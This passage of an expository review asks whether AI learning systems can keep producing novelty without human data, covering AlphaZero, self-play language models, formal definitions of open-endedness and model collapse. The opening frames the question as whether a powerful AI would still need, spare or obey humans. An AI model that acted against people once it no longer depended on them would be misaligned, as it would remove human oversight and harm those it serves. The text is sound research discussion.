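# Whether Learning Systems Can Sustain Open-Ended Novelty Without Human-Generated Input

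## The question and the kinds of human input

Machine learning programs get better at a task by adjusting themselves to data or experience, instead of following rules a programmer wrote in advance. Most of the data comes from people. The language models behind today's chatbots learned from books, websites and computer code, and people then gave them exercises and graded the answers. Researchers have also built systems that do without some of this help, such as programs that learn a board game by playing themselves and language models that write their own exercises. Nobody has settled whether such a system can keep producing new and useful abilities once people stop supplying it with material. Researchers discuss this question under the name of open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing results that are both new and learnable.

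The answer matters for AI safety. Some people expect a powerful AI to spare humans, or to keep obeying them, because it would need them. If a learning system can replace everything people give it, it will no longer need them, and they will lose any protection that need provided.

### How learning systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the simplest kind of training, a program feeds the network an input, compares the output with a target, computes an error score and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats these steps millions of times. A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment, so the text itself supplies the targets. Pretraining is this kind of training on a very large body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text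 it receives. Turning a base model into an assistant or a solver of mathematics problems takes further training.

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the system has no target to copy. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The training program then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Trial and error in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so the surroundings are usually a simulator, a program that imitates a game, a robot's body or a set of web pages.

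Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that fixed datasets and fixed simulators limit a learner in the same way. A fixed collection of text, however large, is incomplete and becomes outdated as the world changes. A fixed simulator contains only what its makers put there. An agent that explores it cleverly can change which of the possible experiences it has, and in what order, but cannot add new ones to the simulator.

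Training also needs a source of rewards. A person can judge each attempt, but this is slow. An automatic verifier is a program that does the checking instead. It runs code against tests, compares an answer with a known one, or uses a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Verifiers that are easy to run are a large part of why mathematics and programming have led this field. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods, that verifiers have limits. A proof checker will accept a faultless proof of the wrong theorem if someone mistranslated the original problem into formal language.

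### Six things people supply

"Human input" covers too much to be useful as a single term. People give a learning system at least six different things:

- examples, meaning records of what people wrote or did, such as text or the moves of expert games;
- tasks, the problems on which the system practises;
- feedback and labels, meaning judgements on particular attempts or items;
- rules and checkers, such as the laws of a game, a simulator, a set of software tests or a proof checker;
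- judgements of what is interesting, which pick out the few problems worth effort from the endless number of possible ones;
- the design of the system, including the network, the training algorithm and the goal.

The kinds of human input are not always easy to separate. A program can mark answers against an expert's answer key, but the expert still has to write a new answer for every new problem. Yang and colleagues count that as human supervision of each item, and it counts as a label here.

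AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, shows that a system can do without one of these inputs while still relying on others. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaZero's ancestor AlphaGo first learned Go from databases of games, and a successor, AlphaGo Zero, replaced the databases with self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied one algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Each network began with random parameters and learned only from games against itself. The chess network overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games and another 64 training the network. In a 100-game match against Stockfish,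 the trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero trained without human examples, with no obvious loss. During training, it independently discovered the twelve openings that human players use most. It also had no human feedback, in the sense that nobody graded its moves.

People did supply the other inputs on the list. They chose the task, winning at chess, and so judged that chess was worth learning. They also supplied perfect knowledge of the rules, which the program used to work out what position follows from a move, when a game has ended and who has won. Silver and colleagues list some smaller inputs too. They shaped the network's inputs and outputs like the board, scaled the random variation in its play to the typical number of legal moves, and capped the length of games, scoring an overlong game of chess or shogi as a draw. When they replaced the board-shaped encoding of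 moves with a flat list, the result was almost identical and training was only slightly slower. The paper's abstract describes the program as having "no domain knowledge except the game rules", but the rules were essential, because without them there is no winner and therefore nothing to learn from.

The opposite confusion arises with language models, where "zero-data" describes training that uses no human-written tasks or answers after pretraining. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model proposes small programming problems and then tries to solve them, while a code interpreter checks both the problems and the solutions. The algorithm requires a pretrained base model, so the model has already learned from an enormous quantity of human writing before it proposes its first problem. AlphaZero was given the rules but no examples, whereas *Absolute Zero* removes human-written exercises but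 still relies on the human text used in pretraining. Both reduce human input, but neither comes close to eliminating it.

### Improving without examples and improving without end

There are two questions tangled up in the subject. Can a system improve without human examples? And can it go on improving indefinitely?

AlphaZero showed that a system can learn without human examples, at least in board games, but it left open whether such a system can keep producing novelty indefinitely. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, argued in *AI-GAs* (2019) that no amount of self-play in Go will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science. The opponent keeps getting better, but the board and the rules stay the same, and a player can only learn what the game contains. Jiang and colleagues extend the point to simulators with adjustable settings,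 such as the layout of a maze. Varying the settings helps for a while, but learning eventually plateaus because the settings cover only the possibilities the designers had in mind.

The opposite combination is just as easy to imagine. Jiang and colleagues describe a hypothetical virtual assistant that talks to users and operates websites for them. Users keep making new requests, the web keeps changing, and engineers keep retraining the assistant on what happened. It might improve for as long as people use it, but it would depend on human examples the whole time.

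Even a stream like that can stop supplying new kinds of data if nobody manages it. Suppose the assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It then visits Amazon more often, so Amazon pages make up more of its new training data. It gets better at using Amazon and earns more reward there, until it never looks anywhere else. To break this loop, someone or something has to deliberately search for data on which the model does badly.

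Biological evolution is the one process known to have sustained open-ended novelty without human input. It went from simple replicators to the human mind with no human examples to work from. Clune treats it as the only existence proof available, and it is hard to dispute that it shows such a process is possible. It is much weaker evidence that one is feasible on computers, since evolution had a planet to run on and, as Clune concedes, used an unfathomable amount of computation.

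Producing endless novelty is also different from becoming more intelligent. In Clune's example, an algorithm that invented new music forever would be open-ended without becoming generally intelligent. An algorithm could also be generally intelligent but not open-ended if it stopped once it passed the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a person.

### Where the idea came from

Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, programs that would learn to produce general AI so that researchers would not have to discover and assemble the parts by hand. The argument drew on the history of computer vision. For decades engineers hand-designed the features that vision systems used to recognise objects, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features performed better. Clune expected the design of learning systems to follow the same path, and proposed automating three parts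 of it: the structure of the network, the learning algorithm, and the training environments.

Environments were the least studied of these, and in Clune's view the hardest. Clune preferred to let a program produce an expanding collection of challenges together with agents that can meet them. The more obvious plan, rewarding a generator for environments that raise some score of general intelligence, fails early on because the score gives no guidance, just as IQ tests would be no help in selecting bacteria. Later it fails because pursuing a score can lead the search into a dead end. An early attempt at Clune's approach, the POET algorithm, generated obstacle courses for simulated walking robots and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. It worked, but its course descriptions could express only rough ground, gaps and stumps, so it could never have generated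 a door or a game of chess.

Clune did not know what an environment generator should be rewarded for in general. The paper's most promising suggestion was to favour environments where skills from earlier environments help but there is still something to learn. Clune also acknowledged that the approach "is not free of building blocks", since somebody has to choose the kind of network, the way populations of agents compete and much else. He was betting that it would need fewer such choices than building an AI by hand.

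Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed agents that invent their own challenges, and Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman had shown that searching for novelty could have practical value. Jiang and colleagues credit all of them, along with Clune, and recast the idea for the era of large models. The field, they wrote, was moving from "learning from data" to "learning what data to learn from". Their version comes with a formula. Given the current agent π, a search program should look for the task m with the highest value of

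C(m, π) + α · (distance of m from the best tasks found so far) − β · (distance of m from a set of seed tasks)

Here C stands for learning potential, roughly how much the agent could still gain from the task, and α and β are weights (the original gives each seed task its own weight). The other two terms are needed because learning potential alone would not guide the search well. A program that writes tasks as computer code will mostly write code that does not run. When the code does run, the task will probably be pointless, and once the search finds a good task it may produce endless variations of it. The distance from earlier finds encourages variety, and the seed tasks keep the search near problems that people cared about when the seeds were chosen. The proposal is for learners that find their own data, but its equation still includes a term for human judgement of what is interesting.

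### What researchers are automating now

Yang and colleagues sort current methods for training language models into five levels, with less human supervision at each level. At L0, a person supplies an answer or a judgement for every training item. At L1, a reusable judge, such as a model trained on people's preferences, can score any number of attempts by human standards. At L2, the reward comes mainly from other sources, such as running code, the outcome of a game or agreement among the model's own answers, but people still provide most of the tasks and environments. At L3, the learning process also generates or finds its own tasks and environments. L4 is an ideal in which everything adapts together and people provide only goals, safety limits and independent checks.

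The survey's table of 34 representative methods gives a rough idea of how far this has gone. In 30 of them the learning process generates or adapts at least some of the tasks, in 27 at least part of the reward, and in only 13 any part of the environment. The high figure for tasks is partly due to selection, since the table covers methods that change what a model practises on. The gap between tasks and environments is still striking, and it is much easier to have a model write a new task than a new environment.

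Researchers are also trying to automate the remaining inputs. Among the surveyed systems, OMNI-EPIC uses a model of interestingness to decide which generated tasks to keep, and the Darwin Gödel Machine automates part of the design by maintaining an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Pretraining is the one input deliberately left out of the ladder. Methods are ranked by who keeps the learning going, not by how much human knowledge the model had at the start, so a method can rank near the top even if its base model was trained on most of the public internet.

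Each step up also reduces reliability somewhat. For example, when the reward is agreement among a model's own answers, training can help at first and then collapse, because the model learns to give consistent answers whether or not they are right. Yang and colleagues found no system that runs entirely without outside input. Game rules, code interpreters, sources of tasks or final goals still come from outside. In the closed-loop experiments they cite, models improved and then plateaued below the level that training with reliable outside answers achieves.

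## How open-ended novelty is defined and measured

Whether a system's novelty has plateaued depends on how novelty is measured. A program that prints ever longer numbers never repeats itself, but few people would call it endlessly inventive. Researchers have tried to define more precisely which kinds of continuing change should count as open-ended novelty.

### Novelty and learnability

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as research papers, aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over any randomness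 in the system.

The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, if the observer stopped learning at time t, there would always be something further ahead that was harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for every T and any two earlier times t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the history always improves the prediction. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who follows the papers of another laboratory. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but the earlier papers help with the later ones.

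Random noise shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. An observer watching steady television static soon learns its statistics, and every later frame is then equally unpredictable. The loss does not rise with T, so the static is not novel. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier kinds carry no information about the next one. A longer history does not help the observer predict it, so the noise is not learnable.

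A fixed syllabus has the opposite defect from the switching channels. Someone who reads all of Wikipedia's articles on elliptic curve cryptography in a sensible order will find that each makes the next easier, but the novelty ends when the articles run out. Hughes and colleagues argue by the same reasoning that a language model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be open-ended for an observer able to model that dataset. They allow for exceptions, since developers retrain models on new data and users keep giving them new material.

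### The choice of observer

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A mouse might find a stream of new aircraft designs unpredictable but could never learn from it. An engineering student could find the designs unpredictable and also learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand every design and find none of them surprising.

The novelty of AlphaZero's training run also depends on the observer. An observer who already knew perfect play in Go, and tracked only how often each version won against it, would find no version novel. An average human player would find the early versions surprising and instructive, but the later ones too strange to learn from. So when people report that they can no longer learn from what a system produces, they may have reached their own limit rather than the system's.

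Human judgement also enters through the loss. The formulas have no term for interestingness, so the observer decides which features of an artifact are worth predicting. A student reading physics papers, for example, ignores the choice of font. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss without knowledge of the system, since otherwise an observer could ignore the real artifacts and invent more interesting ones. They answer the charge of subjectivity by arguing that open-endedness can be measured for any fixed observer. Experimenters could, for instance, test how well people predict a system. This is a fair reply, but it leaves room for disagreement about which observer to choose. Hughes and colleagues choose humans because they want systems that people can understand and use.

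A system can satisfy the definition without having explored its subject thoroughly. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero at Go and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### Novelty without improvement

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. A random walk, in which a point moves one step left or right at random every second, confirms this. At time t, the best prediction of the point's position at a later time T is its current position, and the expected squared error is T − t. For an observer at second 100, the error is 10 for second 110 and 100 for second 200. If the observer waits until second 190, the error for second 200 falls to 10. The walk therefore meets both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions,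 novelty and learnability, forever, even though the point does not improve at anything.

Experiments also show that novel solutions are not always better. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measured how much language-model agents' entries in machine-learning competitions differed from what human competitors had done. The agents found unusual solutions, but these had no more impact than human ones. The study also examined 92 attempts that ranked in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for impact. In these attempts, the agents failed to turn their unusual approach into better results, whether they refined it or dropped it. Because the attempts were selected for low impact, they don't show how often novel approaches fail to improve results.

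Zhu and Van Roy propose measuring useful information instead. They work with bandits, a simple model of learning by trial and error named after slot machines. At each step the agent picks an action, receives a reward that may include some noise, and picks again. Unknown facts about the environment, written θ, determine how good each action is on average. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

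B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the environment θ and the action A, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It measures how much the action depends on the environment, so it is zero for a blind choice, one made without information about the environment. If a blind choice already earns ρ, the bit-equivalent of ρ is also zero, however large ρ is. An environment counts as open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over the first T steps, grow at least in proportion to T.

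If an agent has 1,000 possible actions, identifying one of them takes at most log 1000, or about 6.9 nats, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed that, even if the agent collects unlimited information. For example, without noise, the agent could learn a hidden number to infinitely many decimal places from a single reward, but the extra decimals wouldn't help it choose among the 1,000 actions.

Having infinitely many actions is not enough either. If the actions' values are independent and come from the same distribution, then after T steps an agent has tried at most T actions, so the bit-equivalent is at most log T. This bound is 13.8 nats after a million steps and 27.6 after a trillion. It grows forever, but much too slowly to count as open-ended.

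### A bandit with always more to learn

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that does qualify, the "insatiable" bandit. Picture an endless row of switches. An action turns on any finite number of them, and the reward is the sum of their hidden values, plus noise. The values come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on. An agent that knows a switch's value will turn it on if the value is positive and otherwise leave it off, for a contribution of zero. On average, each known switch therefore adds

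φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

to the expected reward, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−1) is the probability of a value below −1. Knowing 100 switches is worth about 8.3 per step and knowing 1,000 is worth about 83, and there is always another switch to learn. Trying an unknown switch costs 1 on average. If one try revealed its value exactly, the gain of 0.083 per step would repay that cost in twelve steps.

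Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, so this reward of 83 requires at least 166 nats. Knowing which of the first 1,000 switches have positive values, which takes about 437 nats, is enough to earn it.

An agent in this environment can still stop learning. One that considers only the first M switches can learn at most M log 2 nats. Thompson sampling, a standard method, also fails. At each step it makes a random but plausible guess at all the unknown values and acts as if the guess were true. With infinitely many untried switches, about 16% have a positive value in any guess, so the method tries to turn on infinitely many switches whose average value is actually −1.

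The version that works considers a limited number of switches and raises the limit in proportion to the time it has spent learning. People choose that schedule in advance, so even in this idealised case endless learning depends on human design. Zhu and Van Roy list this as a limitation.

### From bandits to richer worlds

The theorems show that endless useful learning is mathematically coherent, and that neither unlimited rewards nor unlimited options guarantee it. They do not show that any real environment resembles the insatiable bandit. In a bandit, actions have no lasting effects on the environment, so one invention cannot make another possible and opponents cannot adapt. Zhu and Van Roy leave environments where actions do have lasting effects to future work. The theorems also put no limit on the agent's memory or computing power, whereas epiplexity measures the structure that a learner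 with limited computation can extract from data.

The negative results are easy to overinterpret. For example, a language model that writes answers 1,000 word fragments long, using a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, has a finite number of possible answers. If each answer counts as an action, the cap is 1,000 × log 50,000, or about 10,800 nats. The model is not open-ended by this definition, but the cap may be too high to matter in practice.

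The positive results also have a weakness, because the bit-equivalent measures how much knowledge a level of performance requires but not how much that performance is worth. One variant of the insatiable bandit is open-ended even though its reward always lies between 0 and 1. In this variant, Zhu and Van Roy's lower bound on the information needed rises from 7.8 nats for an expected reward of 0.99 to 17.0 nats for 0.9999. An agent could keep learning forever while its reward barely improved.

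### Counting innovations in artificial life

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms that reproduce, mutate and compete, faced the measurement problem decades earlier. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a test that works on both simulations and fossils. It starts by choosing components to track, such as genotypes (the different genetic codes in a population) or families of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it survives. From the counters they compute three evolutionary activity statistics:

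- diversity, the number of components present;
- mean activity, the average count of the components present;
- new activity, a measure of how many components have recently survived long enough to look useful.

A component can also survive by luck, so the researchers run a "neutral shadow" of the simulation, with the same mutation rate and the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but with chance alone deciding which organisms reproduce and which die. A genotype in the real run counts as useful only once it has lasted long enough that selection is a better explanation than luck.

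A system belongs to the unbounded class if new activity stays positive while diversity grows without bound. Bedau and colleagues put the fossil record in this class, using one dataset of 7,111 families and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. Echo, a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not qualify at any setting they tried, because its diversity always levelled off.

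Two problems weaken the fossil result. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates growth. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish roughly estimates that splitting one supercontinent into six separate continents would multiply total diversity by about 3.5, because the number of species grows less than proportionally with area. Continental drift could therefore explain a significant part of the growth in diversity over the past 250 million years.

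Channon reports in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that Geb, a simulated world of fighting and reproducing agents, was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. Channon then looked for faults in the test, revised the comparison with the shadow, and found that Geb passed the revised version too. But Geb's world is a grid of 400 squares that each hold at most one agent, and an agent's neural network can have at most 20 nodes. It is doubtful that such a world could keep producing anything most people would call new.

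### Novelty that nobody thought to count

Bedau and colleagues identified a deeper weakness in their own statistics. Researchers must choose which components to count before they start, so the statistics do not directly register a new kind of component. They hoped that major innovations would show up indirectly, as when the appearance of multicellular life makes a count of cell types jump. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, point out that components can also acquire new functions. A feather that first kept an animal warm and later helped it fly would still count as the same component.

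*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the activity statistics as the best test available, but notes that they also fail to distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that merely replace or recombine them. This is a large omission if the goal is a machine that accumulates abilities.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) shows clearly that two measures of novelty can give conflicting results. In 15 long, open-ended simulations, language models interacting with one another kept producing new wording, but the meaning of what they wrote quickly narrowed to a small range. A researcher who counted only new phrases would have judged the conversations inventive. Other single-purpose counts have the same problem, including the number of newly solved environments that researchers have used to track POET.

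One response is to choose some of the measures after seeing what the system does. In their *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report that Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue for starting with general measures, such as activity statistics, and then designing others to fit the system's behavior. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses a language model for much of this work. In its simulated world, language-model agents gather energy, reproduce and leave behind texts for others to use. A separate model reads the records, without intervening, and describes the customs and inventions it finds, so it can use categories that nobody listed beforehand. But this model learned from human writing, so its criteria for a notable invention come largely from people.

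### What a finite experiment can establish

All of these definitions depend on what happens over unlimited time. Hughes and colleagues require that a system always go on to produce a less predictable artifact. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity unbounded only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink to zero as time goes to infinity. Under that rule, a quantity that grows logarithmically forever counts as bounded. No experiment runs long enough to check such conditions, so researchers extrapolate from the trends they observe.

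Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* showed that a rising trend can be weak evidence of open-ended evolution. In one deliberately simple model, parasites spread across a grid of 65,536 hosts, and a parasite did better the more closely its 32-bit code matched its host's. Maley stopped each run when the grid was half full, while diversity was still rising. The model qualified for the same unbounded class as life on Earth, though this took some extrapolation because new activity was still below the level in the neutral shadow when the runs ended. Maley concluded that "no one would be satisfied" with the model as an example of open-ended evolution.

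Stopping early had some justification, however. The number of molecules on the planet limits life's diversity too, and Maley argues that life has not come close to that limit. On this view, biologists have seen only the growth phase, and even the best example of open-endedness is a finite record of a process that has not stopped yet.

Whether a system appears open-ended can depend on how long it runs. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept acquiring surprising new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to plateau. A two-week experiment would not have shown the plateau. Hughes and colleagues therefore describe AdA as finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month. They attribute the plateau to the limited range of tasks and the size of the network, since increasing either one let the agent handle a wider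 range of environments.

In very large systems, repetition can take far longer to appear. López-Díaz and colleagues simulated networks of 100 nodes, which in the ordinary on-off version have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. A deterministic network of this kind must eventually repeat itself, but they observed only a million steps, and a cycle longer than that would look like constant novelty. They therefore present their score as a sign of novelty within a limited period, not as proof of open-endedness.

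A plateau is better evidence than continued growth, but neither is conclusive. Maley notes that the fossil record contains long quiet periods broken by bursts of innovation. The early part of a run sometimes helps predict a plateau. In the conversations between language models, a formula fitted to the first 50 rounds partly predicted where variety would level off, though the researchers treat it as a rule of thumb. An experiment can show only whether novelty continued or stopped by a particular measure, over a particular period and with a given amount of computation. Showing that novelty never ends requires a mathematical proof, which applies to a real system only if the system meets the proof's assumptions.

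## Whether a closed system can produce new information

The data processing inequality is a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the data's source. A closed system receives nothing from outside, as when a language model trains only on its own output. Whether the theorem rules out endless learning in such a system depends on what the system has to learn and how it selects its training data.

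### The objection from information theory

Suppose someone tosses 1,000 coins and reads out the first 600 results. A listener can sort those results, compress them or compute statistics from them, but none of this reveals how the other 400 coins fell. Guesses don't help either, because they have no connection with the coins.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the same reasoning to models that train on their own output. Let X stand for what the model should learn about, such as which answers to some kind of question are correct. Let Zₜ be the model after t rounds. It generates a dataset Dₜ, and the next model, Zₜ₊₁, trains on that dataset alone. Anything Zₜ₊₁ contains about X must have passed through Zₜ, so

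I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

where I is mutual information, here a measure of how much the model reveals about X. At best, a round of training preserves what the model already had. Usually it loses some, because a finite sample leaves things out and training is imperfect. Random sampling makes the output more varied but adds no information about X.

A matching result does without probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program f transforms x, then

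K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed constant. The first billion digits of π look rich, but a short program prints them, so by this measure they contain very little. The same goes for AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the training algorithm both fit in short programs, so anything they produce must be simple too. Taken literally, this means that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

### What limited computation changes

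Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both results assume an observer with unlimited computation. Unlike real learners, such an observer could work out every consequence of the rules of chess at once and would have nothing left to learn.

In cryptography, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. If such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no practical program can tell the sequence from true randomness. By Kolmogorov's measure, the sequence contains little more information than the seed, yet any observer with realistic computing power will find almost every bit unpredictable. The computation has therefore produced new information for that observer, although the information is only noise.

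A useful measure therefore has to separate structure from noise. Finzi and colleagues start from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model H that gives the shortest total description of the data x:

L(x) = the minimum over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the other term is the number needed to specify the data once the model is known. They then admit only programs that run within a time limit T. If P* is the program that gives the shortest total on average for data X, then

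epiplexity: S_T(X) = the length of P* in bits

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = the average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 400,000 bits of a dataset unexplained, while a 50,000-bit program leaves only 300,000. The longer program gives the smaller total, 350,000 bits against 401,000, so the epiplexity is its length, 50,000 bits. If the longer program exceeded the observer's time limit, the epiplexity would be the length of the shorter program, 1,000 bits.

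Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off at each step according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. To estimate epiplexity, they measured roughly how much information the models absorbed during training. The models learned rule 15 quickly because there was little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked like noise. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computation, and the epiplexity was high. Each rule is a table with eight entries and ran for the same number of steps, so neither program length nor running time determines how much learnable structure a program produces.

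### AlphaZero and the Game of Life

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. With unlimited computation, a short program could replace the network by following every possible line of play to the end and choosing the best move. The computation this search requires grows exponentially with the size of the board, so nobody can run it. The network is a feasible substitute because it stores knowledge of openings, tactics and piece values that would otherwise have to come from the search. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation itself produced this information. The parameter count is only a rough guide to how much information was produced, since a network can take up far more space than its information requires.

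Conway's Game of Life is a similar example, but with no opponent. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce stable blocks, patterns that blink, and "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer who can compute every step needs only the rules to predict the future. An observer who cannot do so must learn the kinds of pattern, how fast they move and what happens when they collide, all of which takes longer to describe than the rules.

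Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they found evidence of the effect in rule 54. Models that directly predicted the row 64 steps ahead learned more and more structure as their computing budget grew. Past a certain budget, models that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the measured epiplexity suddenly fell. With enough computation, the simple rule was the better description. Some of the structure a limited learner discovers therefore consists of shortcuts that a more powerful learner would not need.

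Epiplexity counts all the structure a model absorbs from data, whether or not a particular task requires it, so high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness for that task. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and gave it higher epiplexity. After further training, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

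### Derivable facts and observed facts

The data processing inequality still holds, so no amount of computation will reveal how the other 400 coins fell. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a sceptical paper on self-improvement, likewise states that processing "cannot create information about an external mechanism from nothing".

A closed system can compute facts that follow from rules it already has, such as whether a theorem follows from given axioms, who wins a chess position with best play, or what a Game of Life grid will look like after a million steps. Other facts depend on how the world happens to be, such as the melting point of a new alloy or what a particular customer wants. Someone or something has to observe these, unless they follow from laws and measurements already on record.

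Even when a fact can be derived in principle, deriving it can take too much computation to be practical. In another experiment with rule 30, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells, so the model had to infer them from the later ones. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model had to test every combination. Ten hidden cells have 1,024 combinations, and fifty have about 10¹⁵.

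Answering many practical questions takes both computation and observation. A weather forecast combines known laws of physics with today's temperatures and pressures, which someone has to measure. A stored record of observations can also support new discoveries long after the observing stops, because nobody has worked out everything that follows from it. A language model's pretraining text is a very large record of this kind. The inequality limits a learner to what the record contains, which may be far more than any current model has extracted. A model that trains only on its own output, without going back to the record, is limited further, to what it has already absorbed.

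Li and colleagues extend their inequality to systems that receive an outside signal S:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The added term is the information about X that the signal S contains and the model does not already have. The formula fits well when S is a thermometer reading, but less well when S is the verdict of a proof checker, which Li and colleagues also count as an outside signal. The verdict follows entirely from the proof and the rules of logic, so a reasoner with unlimited computation would learn nothing from it. A proof checker helps because real models make mistakes and have not done all the computation. This benefit is easier to describe in Finzi and colleagues' terms, which take into account how much computation is needed.

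### Model collapse

In model collapse, each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, and the results lose variety and accuracy. People often cite experiments showing this as proof that closed systems must decay.

The simplest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a variance of 1. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw the next 100 numbers only from the new curve, and keep repeating this. The usual estimate of variance, the average squared distance from the sample mean, is 1% too low on average because the sample mean is closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean is. The expected variance after k generations is therefore 0.99ᵏ, which is about 37% of its original value after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

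Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the collapse still happens. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in each run still tends to zero. The expected variance stays at 1 because a few runs with very large variance offset the many that shrink. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 36% of the original variance with the correction and about 13% without it.

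Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations before collapse is roughly proportional to the sample size. They also studied a model that only counts how often each word occurs, and found that rare words disappear first. A word that appears λ times in the original text survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For 100 generations, this bound is above 99.99% for a word that appeared 1,000 times but only about 5% for one that appeared five times.

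Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave an influential early demonstration of model collapse in a real language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then had each model generate a dataset of the same size to train the next. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the damage was minor. They concluded that data from genuine human interactions would become more valuable, an idea also used in arguments that AI would have reason to preserve people.

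The set-up was unfavourable in several ways. The model was small, and nobody filtered its output. It generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. The researchers also discarded the original data after the first generation, except in the runs that kept 10% of it.

### Keeping the old data

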